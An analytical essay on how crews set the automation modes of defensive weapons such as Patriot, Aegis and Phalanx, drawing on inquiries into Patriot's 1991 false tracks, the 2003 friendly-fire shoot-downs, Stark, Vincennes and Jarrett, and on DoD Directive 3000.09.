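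Releasing chaff by mistake in response to an airliner does almost no harm, but firing guns at it might kill everyone on board. This difference justifies automating chaff at a much lower level of threat than guns. Knowing that a ship was in automatic mode is therefore little help in judging the risk to friendly aircraft unless one also knows which responses the mode covered.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

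The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the department designs, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions, but it does not prescribe a mode for any particular situation. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department kept this phrase unchanged from the 2012 version.

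The directive is more concrete about the controls, requiring an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example because it clearly indicates which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The red and green lights of the Fire Inhibit Switch give very clear status feedback. Patriot's blinking number, from 1987, would meet this standard less well, because it showed an operator that the list was out of date but not how it had changed.

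New autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode, need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target objects and not people. Galluch would turn to Auto-Special under those conditions. Until 2023, an exempt weapon also had to be in the same place as the people it defended, so that, as Scharre notes, somebody could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that requirement, so a supervised weapon may now be elsewhere on the network. Its operators then depend more on the interface and the data link to stop it.

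A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update the directive again. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the time limit as 90 days, which ran out in early September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new text. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to use their own judgement.

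In June 2026, a Defense Department official responded to such concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That is true only in a loose sense, because nobody has to approve a shot in Auto-Special and the directive expressly provides for supervised weapons that select and engage targets. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the update was not a great worry because the military will want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully write the central role of human judgement into law.

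Congress was considering two approaches in the summer of 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee's bill instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and leaves most of the detail to the department, while the Senate's draft is more specific, though its final passage was uncertain. The Senate draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels.

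### Orders and practice

Galluch's account of months without active doctrine is the closest these sources come to a record of use, but it is one captain's recollection. Galluch gave it to a visiting writer as head of a training centre, and the Aegis community has had good reason to stress its caution since the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The simulator runs show what a good team can do with its commander present.

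Crews could also follow the same written rules and use the settings very differently. Under Galluch's rule, a captain activates doctrine when a fight seems likely. One captain could follow it and never activate a doctrine statement outside a test, while another, in waters where missiles might come at any hour, kept Auto-Special on for weeks. A Patriot operator who followed the 1987 manual could have spent an entire tour in either mode, depending on the unit's procedures.

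## The Patriot missile system, 1984 to the present

When the U.S. Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board. This is the best-documented case of drift in a weapon system. The drift reversed in some units during the 1991 Gulf War, when they went back to letting operators decide.

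### A mode that came with the software

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The studies supported the opposite view, at least for use against aircraft, because they found the engagement software "brittle": it handled situations its designers had foreseen but did badly in strange or ambiguous ones. The first guidance to units was also cautious about automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army still included it because the logic was available from Safeguard and some Cold War emergencies might have called for it.

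It is hard to tell how firm the prohibition was. The 1987 manual left the choice of mode to each unit's procedures, which is hard to reconcile with a standing order against one of the two modes. The order may have been in another document, or it may have lapsed by 1987.

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft. According to Barbera's *The Patriot Missile System* (1994), a software change in 1988 gave it a limited defence against one class of ballistic missile, and an improved version with a new warhead and fuze followed in 1990. Patriot had never been used in combat when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Five months later, its crews were defending airfields and cities against Scud missiles, although the early warnings about automatic mode had not been written with those targets in mind.

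### The first week of the 1991 war

The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of wartime logs from about nine years later, states that in the opening days of the war, computers directed the batteries' response and the soldiers had no part in the decision to fire.

On 18 January, the day after the air campaign began, Patriots in Saudi Arabia started reacting to missiles that did not exist. Their radars were picking up electronic noise from American equipment, including radar planes, jamming pods on fighters and communications gear. Some of the noise entered through the back of the radar unit, which the designers had not shielded from stray signals, and flawed software registered the noise as targets. The Department counted 20 false detections. According to one report, the Patriots fired 22 missiles at these false targets, though an Army official later admitted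 to 24.

For comparison, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) analysed 33 attempts to intercept a Scud, which it estimated were about 38% of the war's total. That implies about 87 missiles fired at real Scuds, so the batteries fired roughly one missile at nothing for every four they fired at a Scud.

One of the phantoms was widely reported as the first Scud interception in history, credited to a battery of the 2nd Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, over Dhahran. Barbera was still repeating the story in 1994. The US Department of Defense found that the first real missile attack on the region came on the evening of 20 January, some two days later. Hawley dates the era of lethal autonomy from the moment Patriot operators switched to automatic and engaged their first Scud, but the engagement reported as the first was probably with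 radio noise.

Patriot units then revised their procedures and switched to what the US Department of Defense calls a manual mode, in which operators decided when to fire. The Department's sources for this are a 1996 article and an Army summary, dated 24 January 1991, of Patriot's engagement modes against ballistic missiles. The Department found no sign that any battery engaged a false target after 23 January. The Army had also changed the software and put makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars, and the Department presumes that these repairs were responsible. The switch to manual mode may also have helped, because operators could now decline doubtful targets. Both changes came within about a week, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

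"Manual" here presumably means something close to semi-automatic mode, since Patriot has no fully manual mode. The episode qualifies Hawley's view that ballistic missile engagements are too quick and complex for a person in the loop. At least some units evidently thought an operator could still decide whether to launch, even though nobody in the van could have calculated the intercept. It is unclear how many units made the change or whether they kept it until the end of the war.

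Israel made the same change, switching its Patriots to "manual instead of automatic", as the journalist Rick Atkinson recalls in PBS Frontline's *Atkinson on the scuds*. He says this caused friction with the Americans almost throughout the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, four Patriot batteries in Israel had American crews and two had Israeli crews. Atkinson does not specify whether the American crews also switched to manual.

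The Israelis had studied the interceptions closely and doubted that Patriot was destroying many Scuds. If they were right, their choice was sensible under the cost rule, because a system that stops few missiles in either mode offers too little benefit to justify the risk to friendly aircraft.

According to Barbera's summary, a 1992 review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that Patriot computers had saved some engagement data on tape or paper. These records often included whether the system or its operator had judged the target a threat and launched. Someone could once have used them to count how often each did so. The count would have covered only part of the war, but it would have been far better evidence than anyone's recollection.

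### What the Army learned from it

During the war and for some weeks afterwards, the Army maintained that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, or 96%. It later lowered the figure several times, to just under 60%. Lewis and Postol thought even this was far too high. They reviewed news footage of 18 engagements and found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any Scud warhead. The footage is imprecise, because a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames, but many of the misses were several times larger than that. Other analysts judged Patriot more favourably. Barbera quotes the physicist Peter Zimmerman, who told Congress that Patriot had been an astounding success even if it only halved the severe damage in Israel.

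Whatever the true figure was, the early one contributed to the complacency that Hawley blames for the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The phantom launches could have served as a warning, but they did little harm beyond wasting missiles, and none of the rumoured close calls with friendly aircraft ended in a loss. A false track is harmless if the sky around it is empty, as it evidently was in the first week of 1991.

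In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project for the air defence school at Fort Bliss in Texas. Research on automation persuaded him that the Army would have problems, but he failed to convince the people who developed the system and its training. He then wrote up his argument in a paper, and moved to other work when the project ended that year. Twelve years later, an officer who had helped to investigate the 2003 shoot-downs told him that the paper had "predicted everything". Outsiders cannot fully verify that claim, because Hawley and two colleagues published the paper only in 2005, after the shoot-downs.

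Over the same decade, the Army cut Patriot operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Meanwhile, operational tests showed that the software confused one kind of track with another. Hawley reported in 2007 that the developers never fully fixed this problem and that the operators' training did not cover it. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

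Part of the shift was justified because Patriot's main target had changed from aircraft to ballistic missiles, whose greater speed favours the automatic setting. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A careful crew would therefore probably have moved some way toward automation between 1984 and 2003. But the theory does not justify failing to account for the risk of shooting at friendly aircraft, which remained while crews were becoming worse at identifying them. An Army briefing on the war, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, concluded that officers' skill at tracking ordinary air traffic had wasted away because they had concentrated on ballistic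 missiles for twelve years.

Most of the evidence of drift in the years between the wars comes from Hawley. According to his 2007 paper, crews turned "by degrees" from operators into supervisors as engineers added automation to meet new threats. No single decision is publicly known to have made automatic the normal setting.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The fullest official account of the first shoot-down is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The board had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

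The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, early the next morning in Kuwait, it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the jet instantly.

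The board found faults in the Patriot battery, the aircraft and the route planning. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types that existed worldwide, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not fall back on Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft were using, because nobody had loaded the codes. The planners of the return route had not taken the Patriot batteries into account.

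The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a cause, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay to a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. A battery can be autonomous in this sense in either engagement mode.

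The Army briefing has the same ambiguity. According to Government Executive, the briefing recommended that crews operate their systems manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". The second recommendation may well have been about batteries that had lost contact with their battalions, not about automatic operation.

The British summary doesn't specify which mode the battery was in, but both it and Scharre's account suggest that a person approved the shot. The summary states that the crew launched the missile, that they had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. In Scharre's account, a young lieutenant had to make the decision.

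Other accounts implicate automatic mode. In a set of student slides, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) writes that the 2003 shoot-downs were "believed to be" in that mode, but does not explain who believed it or why. Hawley, a better source, blames the Tornado's loss on the habit of switching to automatic, and says that after the loss commanders found a way for the system to "remain" in that mode.

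These accounts may be compatible. Hawley writes that in April the batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that by 2003 crews could automate ballistic missile engagements and still approve all others themselves. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so firing at it could have required a person's approval even if the battery was otherwise on automatic. Alternatively, the whole system may have been on automatic, and the board may have counted a failure to stop the countdown as a decision to fire. The first explanation fits the board's wording better, and the board had spoken to the witnesses, so somebody in the van most likely ordered the shot.

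If so, the Tornado shootdown is evidence that an approval step can fail completely. The Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had learned to react quickly and trust the computer, and they believed a missile was about to hit them.

The accounts also disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, while the board gives a minute. Bertuccelli estimates that a Patriot crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a track, so the crew had time for a proper check by the board's estimate but hardly by Hawley's. Hawley doesn't explain the figure, but may have counted only the last stage of the engagement. The board's estimate deserves more weight because it comes from an investigation of this specific event.

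### An F-16 and an empty van

Three days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported in July 2003 that the crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

The magazine gives no source for this detail. If it is right, the battery had no human in the loop or on the loop. Fear of being hit also gave the crew a strong reason to let the machine work alone, regardless of its speed or accuracy. The expected-cost rule leaves out this motive.

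The Patriot did not fire at the F-16. By then its launchers may have been on standby.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby and left the batteries on automatic. Hawley interprets this as a way to get a second look before any engagement, and it seems to have worked for about ten days.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from the area of Karbala, in central Iraq. The Army's battalion command post received reports of an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' setting or forgot it in the rush.

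Hawley attributes the false ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar, much the same kind of fault that had produced the false tracks of 1991. This time, however, an aircraft was nearby. The newest Patriot missile, the PAC-3, turns on its own radar seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by collision. The seeker searched where the computer had predicted the ballistic missile would be and detected Lieutenant Nathan White's jet.

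Twenty months later, U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, released a shorter account that differs from Hawley's on several points. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports on that account.

| | Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the radars showed | The jet, which two batteries and the command post took for a missile | A false track, with the jet close by |
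| The order | Launch two missiles | Bring the launchers to ready |
| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand |

The two accounts in the last row are compatible, since the Army could have declined to follow its board. The difference over the order matters more. A summary of the case might easily say that the command post "ordered" a launch, because its order had that effect. A plain order to fire is harder to reconcile with Hawley's detailed story about standby launchers and a forgotten setting. Hawley also had access to people who had investigated the case. However, he was writing fourteen years later, and the other account does not mention the standby arrangement. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes in any of these incidents.

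Hawley does not mention that, according to Central Command's summary, one battery reported a missile and seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported one and concluded that it was heading for them. Everyone involved became "increasingly confident". But if interference had created the track, it could have misled both radars in the same way, making the second report much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

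The standby arrangement was a fire inhibit that in principle did the same job as the key on an Aegis ship. The two differ in what the person lifting the inhibit can be expected to know. On the ship, the tactical action officer sits with the crew that activated the doctrine, and a green light means that the weapons can fire. In an automatic Patriot battery, switching from standby to "ready" had become the last human step before launch, although the word suggests a stage of preparation. The person who took that step was at another site and had to remember how the batteries were set.

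Semi-automatic mode would have avoided this problem, because an operator in the van would still have had to order the shot. The operator might have fired anyway, given how sure everyone was by then, but one more person would have known that the next press of a switch would launch a missile.

The Army's board blamed the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered that unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

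### Putting people back in charge

Criticism began at once. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the military should have stopped using the system after the first loss until it knew the cause.

After the second loss, the Air Force came close to doing that when it took away the batteries' authority to fire. Hawley points out that Air Force permission often comes too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. The batteries did not launch again, and luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles for them to stop. The order was defensible because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, but it would have been a poor rule for a heavy missile attack. Even so, Hawley found similar restrictions still in force in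 2017.

The Defense Science Board wanted a more lasting change. An unclassified extract from its full report, which Hawley quotes, recommends moving Patriot from a fully automated philosophy to a "man-in-the-loop" one. It also recommends training crews on confusing scenarios that include surprises. The public summary is slightly softer and recommends more operator "oversight and control", which a crew on the loop could also exercise.

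Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". The researchers spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train. They recommended redesigning the crews' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and training them well enough to make those decisions. An Army board had already concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

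In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) criticize the Army for having taught air battles as a fixed routine, the same way it taught crews to set up the equipment. Crews became good at the routine and mistook this for readiness. But the computer can handle routine cases without them, and crews are useful in the unusual cases that drills leave out. Hawley and Mares wanted crews to learn that the computer is usually right but not always. They admit that this is difficult to teach, because a crew that distrusts everything is also ineffective.

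The Army tried several of these ideas together in a field test in 2006. New software was meant to correct faults from the war, and a new fire coordination centre in the battalion command post was to take over the firing decision from the two people in each battery's van. The designers modelled the centre loosely on the command room of an Aegis cruiser. Before the test, soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, according to Hawley, simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". An Army evaluation concluded that operating the upgraded system required more skill than the Army's training standard provided.

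By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to the chain of firing decisions, and trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's labels. But training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. The old mistakes recurred when a test departed from its script.

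Patriot crews have since fought in Ukraine and, in 2026, in the Gulf. Ukraine's crews have faced ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones together. That is much closer to the mixed war the Defense Science Board expected than anything crews faced in 2003. Hawley's assessment predates both conflicts, so it doesn't cover the settings crews chose in them.

### Does poor training make a system automatic?

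Hawley's most quoted conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". On this view, the mode setting matters little if operators cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, because they will approve whatever the computer proposes in semi-automatic mode and fail to stop it in automatic mode.

The Tornado shootdown partly supports Hawley's view. If the crew approved the shot, their approval only briefly delayed the effect of the computer's mistake. But the British board described the crew as "fully trained". They had received the training the Army wanted, which taught them to fire early. A crew with less of this training might have hesitated, and according to the board's analysis, a delay would probably have saved the jet. The content of the training seems to have done more harm than any shortage of it, although Hawley objects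 to both.

Hawley also overlooks what happens when a crew does nothing. If the crew freezes, argues or runs for shelter, the system does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does fire in automatic mode. The setting therefore matters most for the crews he has in mind, since an expert crew has a fair chance of catching an error in either mode. But in semi-automatic mode, a crew that freezes will also let a real missile through.

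Some evidence suggests that the crews of 2003 did more than approve the system's decisions. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery during the invasion, recalls in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist and labelled American aircraft as ballistic missiles. The operators wondered whether what they saw was real. The batteries shot down two friendly jets. The operators' doubts may have kept the other false tracks from ending the same way, but so may having launchers on standby, or the tracks may have vanished before anyone could act on them.

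Testing Hawley's claim would require knowing what share of the system's wrong recommendations crews reject. If a poorly trained crew rejects almost none, it is equivalent to an automatic system, at least for mistaken shots. If it rejects a third, the approval step is saving aircraft, and a commander who removes that step because the crew is weak would cause more mistaken shots. The organisers of the 2006 field test could have measured this share because they knew which tracks were friendly, but Hawley's account does not report it.

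## Warships in combat and in accidents

Patriot's known accidents mostly involved firing at friendly aircraft. Warship crews have made the same mistake, but some ships have also been hit while their defences were switched off or turned down, so the naval record covers both errors in the cost rule. The official inquiry reports on the American frigate *Stark* and cruiser *Vincennes* reconstruct the crews' actions almost minute by minute, although the Navy has blacked out parts of both.

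### USS *Stark*, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at *Stark*, which was patrolling the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the attack was apparently a mistake. *Stark* never fired a weapon. The formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under a freedom-of-information request, found that the ship's Phalanx gun was in "stand-by" throughout the attack. Stand-by is a step below manual mode, because nobody has set the gun to engage anything.

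The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave reporters a different account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, he says the gun was in manual mode and there was too little time to switch it to automatic. The inquiry is the better source for that evening because it held formal hearings and had the ship's records. But Brindel also says, in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

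Nobody seems to have chosen stand-by specifically for that evening. Brindel believed the ship was at a readiness level called Condition III Yellow, while the officers on watch believed it was at Condition III White. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the weapons control officer had therefore not set up his console for Yellow. The Phalanx operator had gone to the toilet with the senior technician's permission, but had not told either officer in charge of the watch.

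| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves his post |
| 20:58 | *Stark*'s radar picks up the Mirage about 70 miles away |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to warn the pilot by radio, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody on watch notices |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile; the tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
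| 21:08 | The Mirage fires again; the crew sends two radio warnings and arms the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The time budget, meaning the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which firing still helps, was nearly four minutes counting from the turn and about two counting from the first launch. One sailor armed the chaff launchers in about 45 seconds, even though he had to go out on deck to do it. The crew probably also had time to change the gun's mode, if someone had been at the console and seen a reason to.

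The tactical action officer expected the Mirage to fly past, which was reasonable given Iraq's earlier flights. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships.

Automatic mode might still not have saved *Stark*. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks that the Phalanx gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned its side to the attacker. The missiles came in 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, and *Stark* held the same course throughout. The gun was also in doubtful condition. The crew had not fired it for eight weeks, although the maintenance schedule called for a monthly test firing, and a badly connected wire had sometimes made it fail one of its checks.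 The Navy has blacked out the investigators' opinions, so their view of whether the gun could have stopped the missiles is not public.

Brindel's worry about friendly aircraft is a good reason for keeping Phalanx on a cautious setting most of the time, but a weak reason for doing so during those few minutes. The crew predicted that the Mirage would pass four miles away, and Phalanx destroys targets within about one mile. In automatic, it would not have fired at the Mirage unless the prediction was wrong, in which case something dangerous was coming at the ship. The crew would have had to check only for other aircraft close by, such as helicopters.

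Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer *Coontz*. When it came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned toward the ship. None of these steps let the ship fire by itself, but they took almost no effort and left the crew much closer to being able to shoot.

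In a similar case off Beirut on 14 July 2006, a Hezbollah anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* and killed four sailors. The crew had not activated the ship's missile defences. Israeli intelligence did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile, and many Israeli aircraft were reportedly flying nearby. Given those beliefs, the cost rule would also have led to a low setting, but both crews greatly underestimated the chance that a track was hostile.

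### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

After the attack on *Stark*, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that a ship did not have to wait for someone to shoot at it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the change in an endorsement to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revision concerned what captains could do and did not address how they set their weapons.

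On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The flight's route led almost directly over the ship. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and *Vincennes* turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the command room. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from *Vincennes* destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

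The Navy has blacked out the first item in the inquiry's list of active combat doctrine, so the weapons doctrine in force that morning is not public. But the console recordings leave little doubt that people fired the missiles, because they show the anti-air warfare coordinator working through steps that Auto-Special would have made unnecessary. One operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, and the system rejected the requests because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons while the screen displayed a prompt to choose a weapon. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05 Greenwich time. The coordinator pressed the right button three seconds later, and the missiles left the ship 14 seconds after that.

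*Vincennes* did have one weapon in automatic mode, a Phalanx gun with "hold fire" on. Its other Phalanx was out of order. Combining automatic mode with a hold partly solves Brindel's problem, since the gun could not shoot at a friendly aircraft while the hold was on, and the crew only had to lift the hold if a missile appeared. The Patriot batteries of 2003 had a similar arrangement when their launchers were on standby, and it worked only as long as everybody remembered what lifting the hold would do.

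The crew of *Vincennes* believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's own tapes contradict them on almost every point.

| | What crew members reported | What the investigators established |
|---|---|---|
| Radio identity code | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s | Only a civilian code from this aircraft |
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,000 feet and rising |
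| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Course | Out of the airway and into an attack profile | Inside the airway, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft that was still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield and not moved its range setting to follow the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, but he found no matching flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and Flight 655 was late.

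A petty officer made the false reports of falling altitude, repeating them at every pause on the internal voice circuit and shouting by the end. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but did not look. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude. When one officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

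The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles away and had no Aegis system. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and he considered the F-14 a poor weapon against ships. Some of his sailors had read the civilian code and were calling out that it was a commercial flight. The crew of *Sides* had an easier job because their ship was not in a gunfight or in the aircraft's path, but they had enough information to doubt the F-14 report without additional automation.

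### Would well-written doctrine have held fire?

In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that the Patriot crews trusted automation too much, whereas more automation might have helped *Vincennes*. He notes that the airliner was on a commercial route and answering IFF, so Aegis with well-crafted doctrine should not have fired at it, and he argues that a computer would not have lost track of the facts during a gun battle.

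The tapes support him on the facts. The system had the correct altitude, speed and civilian code while the crew was passing around the wrong ones. One of the stored rules that the Navy released would automatically label some unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies, but only if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The Airbus was far below both limits, climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots.

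But if Rogers had activated Auto-Special with equally narrow criteria, aimed at fast missiles, the computer would have ignored the airliner. The decision would have stayed with Rogers, who would have heard the same reports and had the same firing key. A person can still fire on a target when the doctrine does not. Auto-Special could have changed the outcome only if its criteria had also covered aircraft and Rogers had taken the computer's failure to fire as a reason to doubt his crew.

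Doctrine for aircraft would have been much harder to write. Iranian F-14s on patrol typically flew at 350 to 400 knots, about the same speed as the airliner, and an airliner heading straight for the ship is on the same course as an attacker. Criteria based on the crew's labels would have been worse. American guidance in the Gulf required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew of *Vincennes* then changed the airliner's label to F-14. If the doctrine had been to fire at approaching F-14s, Aegis might well have fired sooner than Rogers did.

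A rule to spare any aircraft transmitting a civilian code would have saved Flight 655, but an attacker could have copied the code. Crowe raises this possibility in defending Rogers, and points out that Iranian F-4s had sent no code when they threatened American ships that April. The rule might still have been sensible in a sea more than half covered by air corridors. It would have required a captain to accept some risk to the ship to protect airliners, and software could not make that decision about rules of engagement.

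The inquiry also shows that the wording of a stored rule can be a poor guide to what the system did. Two of the ship's rules were supposed to alert the crew to inbound aircraft at 45 to 55 miles and at 15 to 30 miles. Flight 655 was inbound from 47 miles and crossed all of the second band. The rules as worded should have produced an alert, but the investigators found that no target triggered one. The released text may omit some of the criteria.

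Scharre also writes that an Iranian F-14 took off close to the airliner and that the crew confused the two tracks. The inquiry reported no F-14 takeoff. It reported that a C-130 transport left about seven minutes after the Airbus, and that a radar supervisor on *Vincennes* had established that the approaching track was a single aircraft. The computer's task would therefore have been simpler than Scharre suggests.

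He is probably right that any doctrine a careful captain would have activated that morning would not have triggered a launch. But automatic firing looks less useful for preventing the accident than help with identification. Crowe recommended studying a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. With that display, Rogers could have seen in any engagement mode that the shouted reports were wrong.

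### USS *Jarrett* and HMS *Broadsword*

*Jarrett*, a frigate of the same class as *Stark*, had its Phalanx in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February the frigate was two to three miles from the battleship *Missouri*, which was shelling an Iraqi-held island. *Missouri* launched chaff to confuse a missile, and *Jarrett*'s gun fired a short burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, and nobody was hurt.

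Accounts disagree about whether the burst was fired during a real missile attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* places it during an attack in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a later false alarm, after *Gloucester* had left, when another British ship mistook smoke from an oil well for a launch. The War Zone's account is more specific about the sequence of events, but the Department of Defense's is the official one.

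The U.S. Department of Defense does not say who put the gun in automatic or why. The choice was easy to defend because there were Silkworm missiles on the coast. The Department also attributes the burst to a malfunction without describing the fault, but chaff that resembles a target on a missile's radar may also resemble one on a gun's radar. In manual mode, a person would have had to approve the burst and might have recognised the chaff. The crew could also have kept the gun in automatic and blocked it from firing towards *Missouri*, but this would have left a gap in their ship's defence on that side.

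Launching chaff is normally about the safest response a ship can automate, but here it was dangerous because a neighbouring ship had a gun in automatic mode. Each captain's setting may have been sensible for that ship alone, but neither crew was well placed to predict how the two settings would interact.

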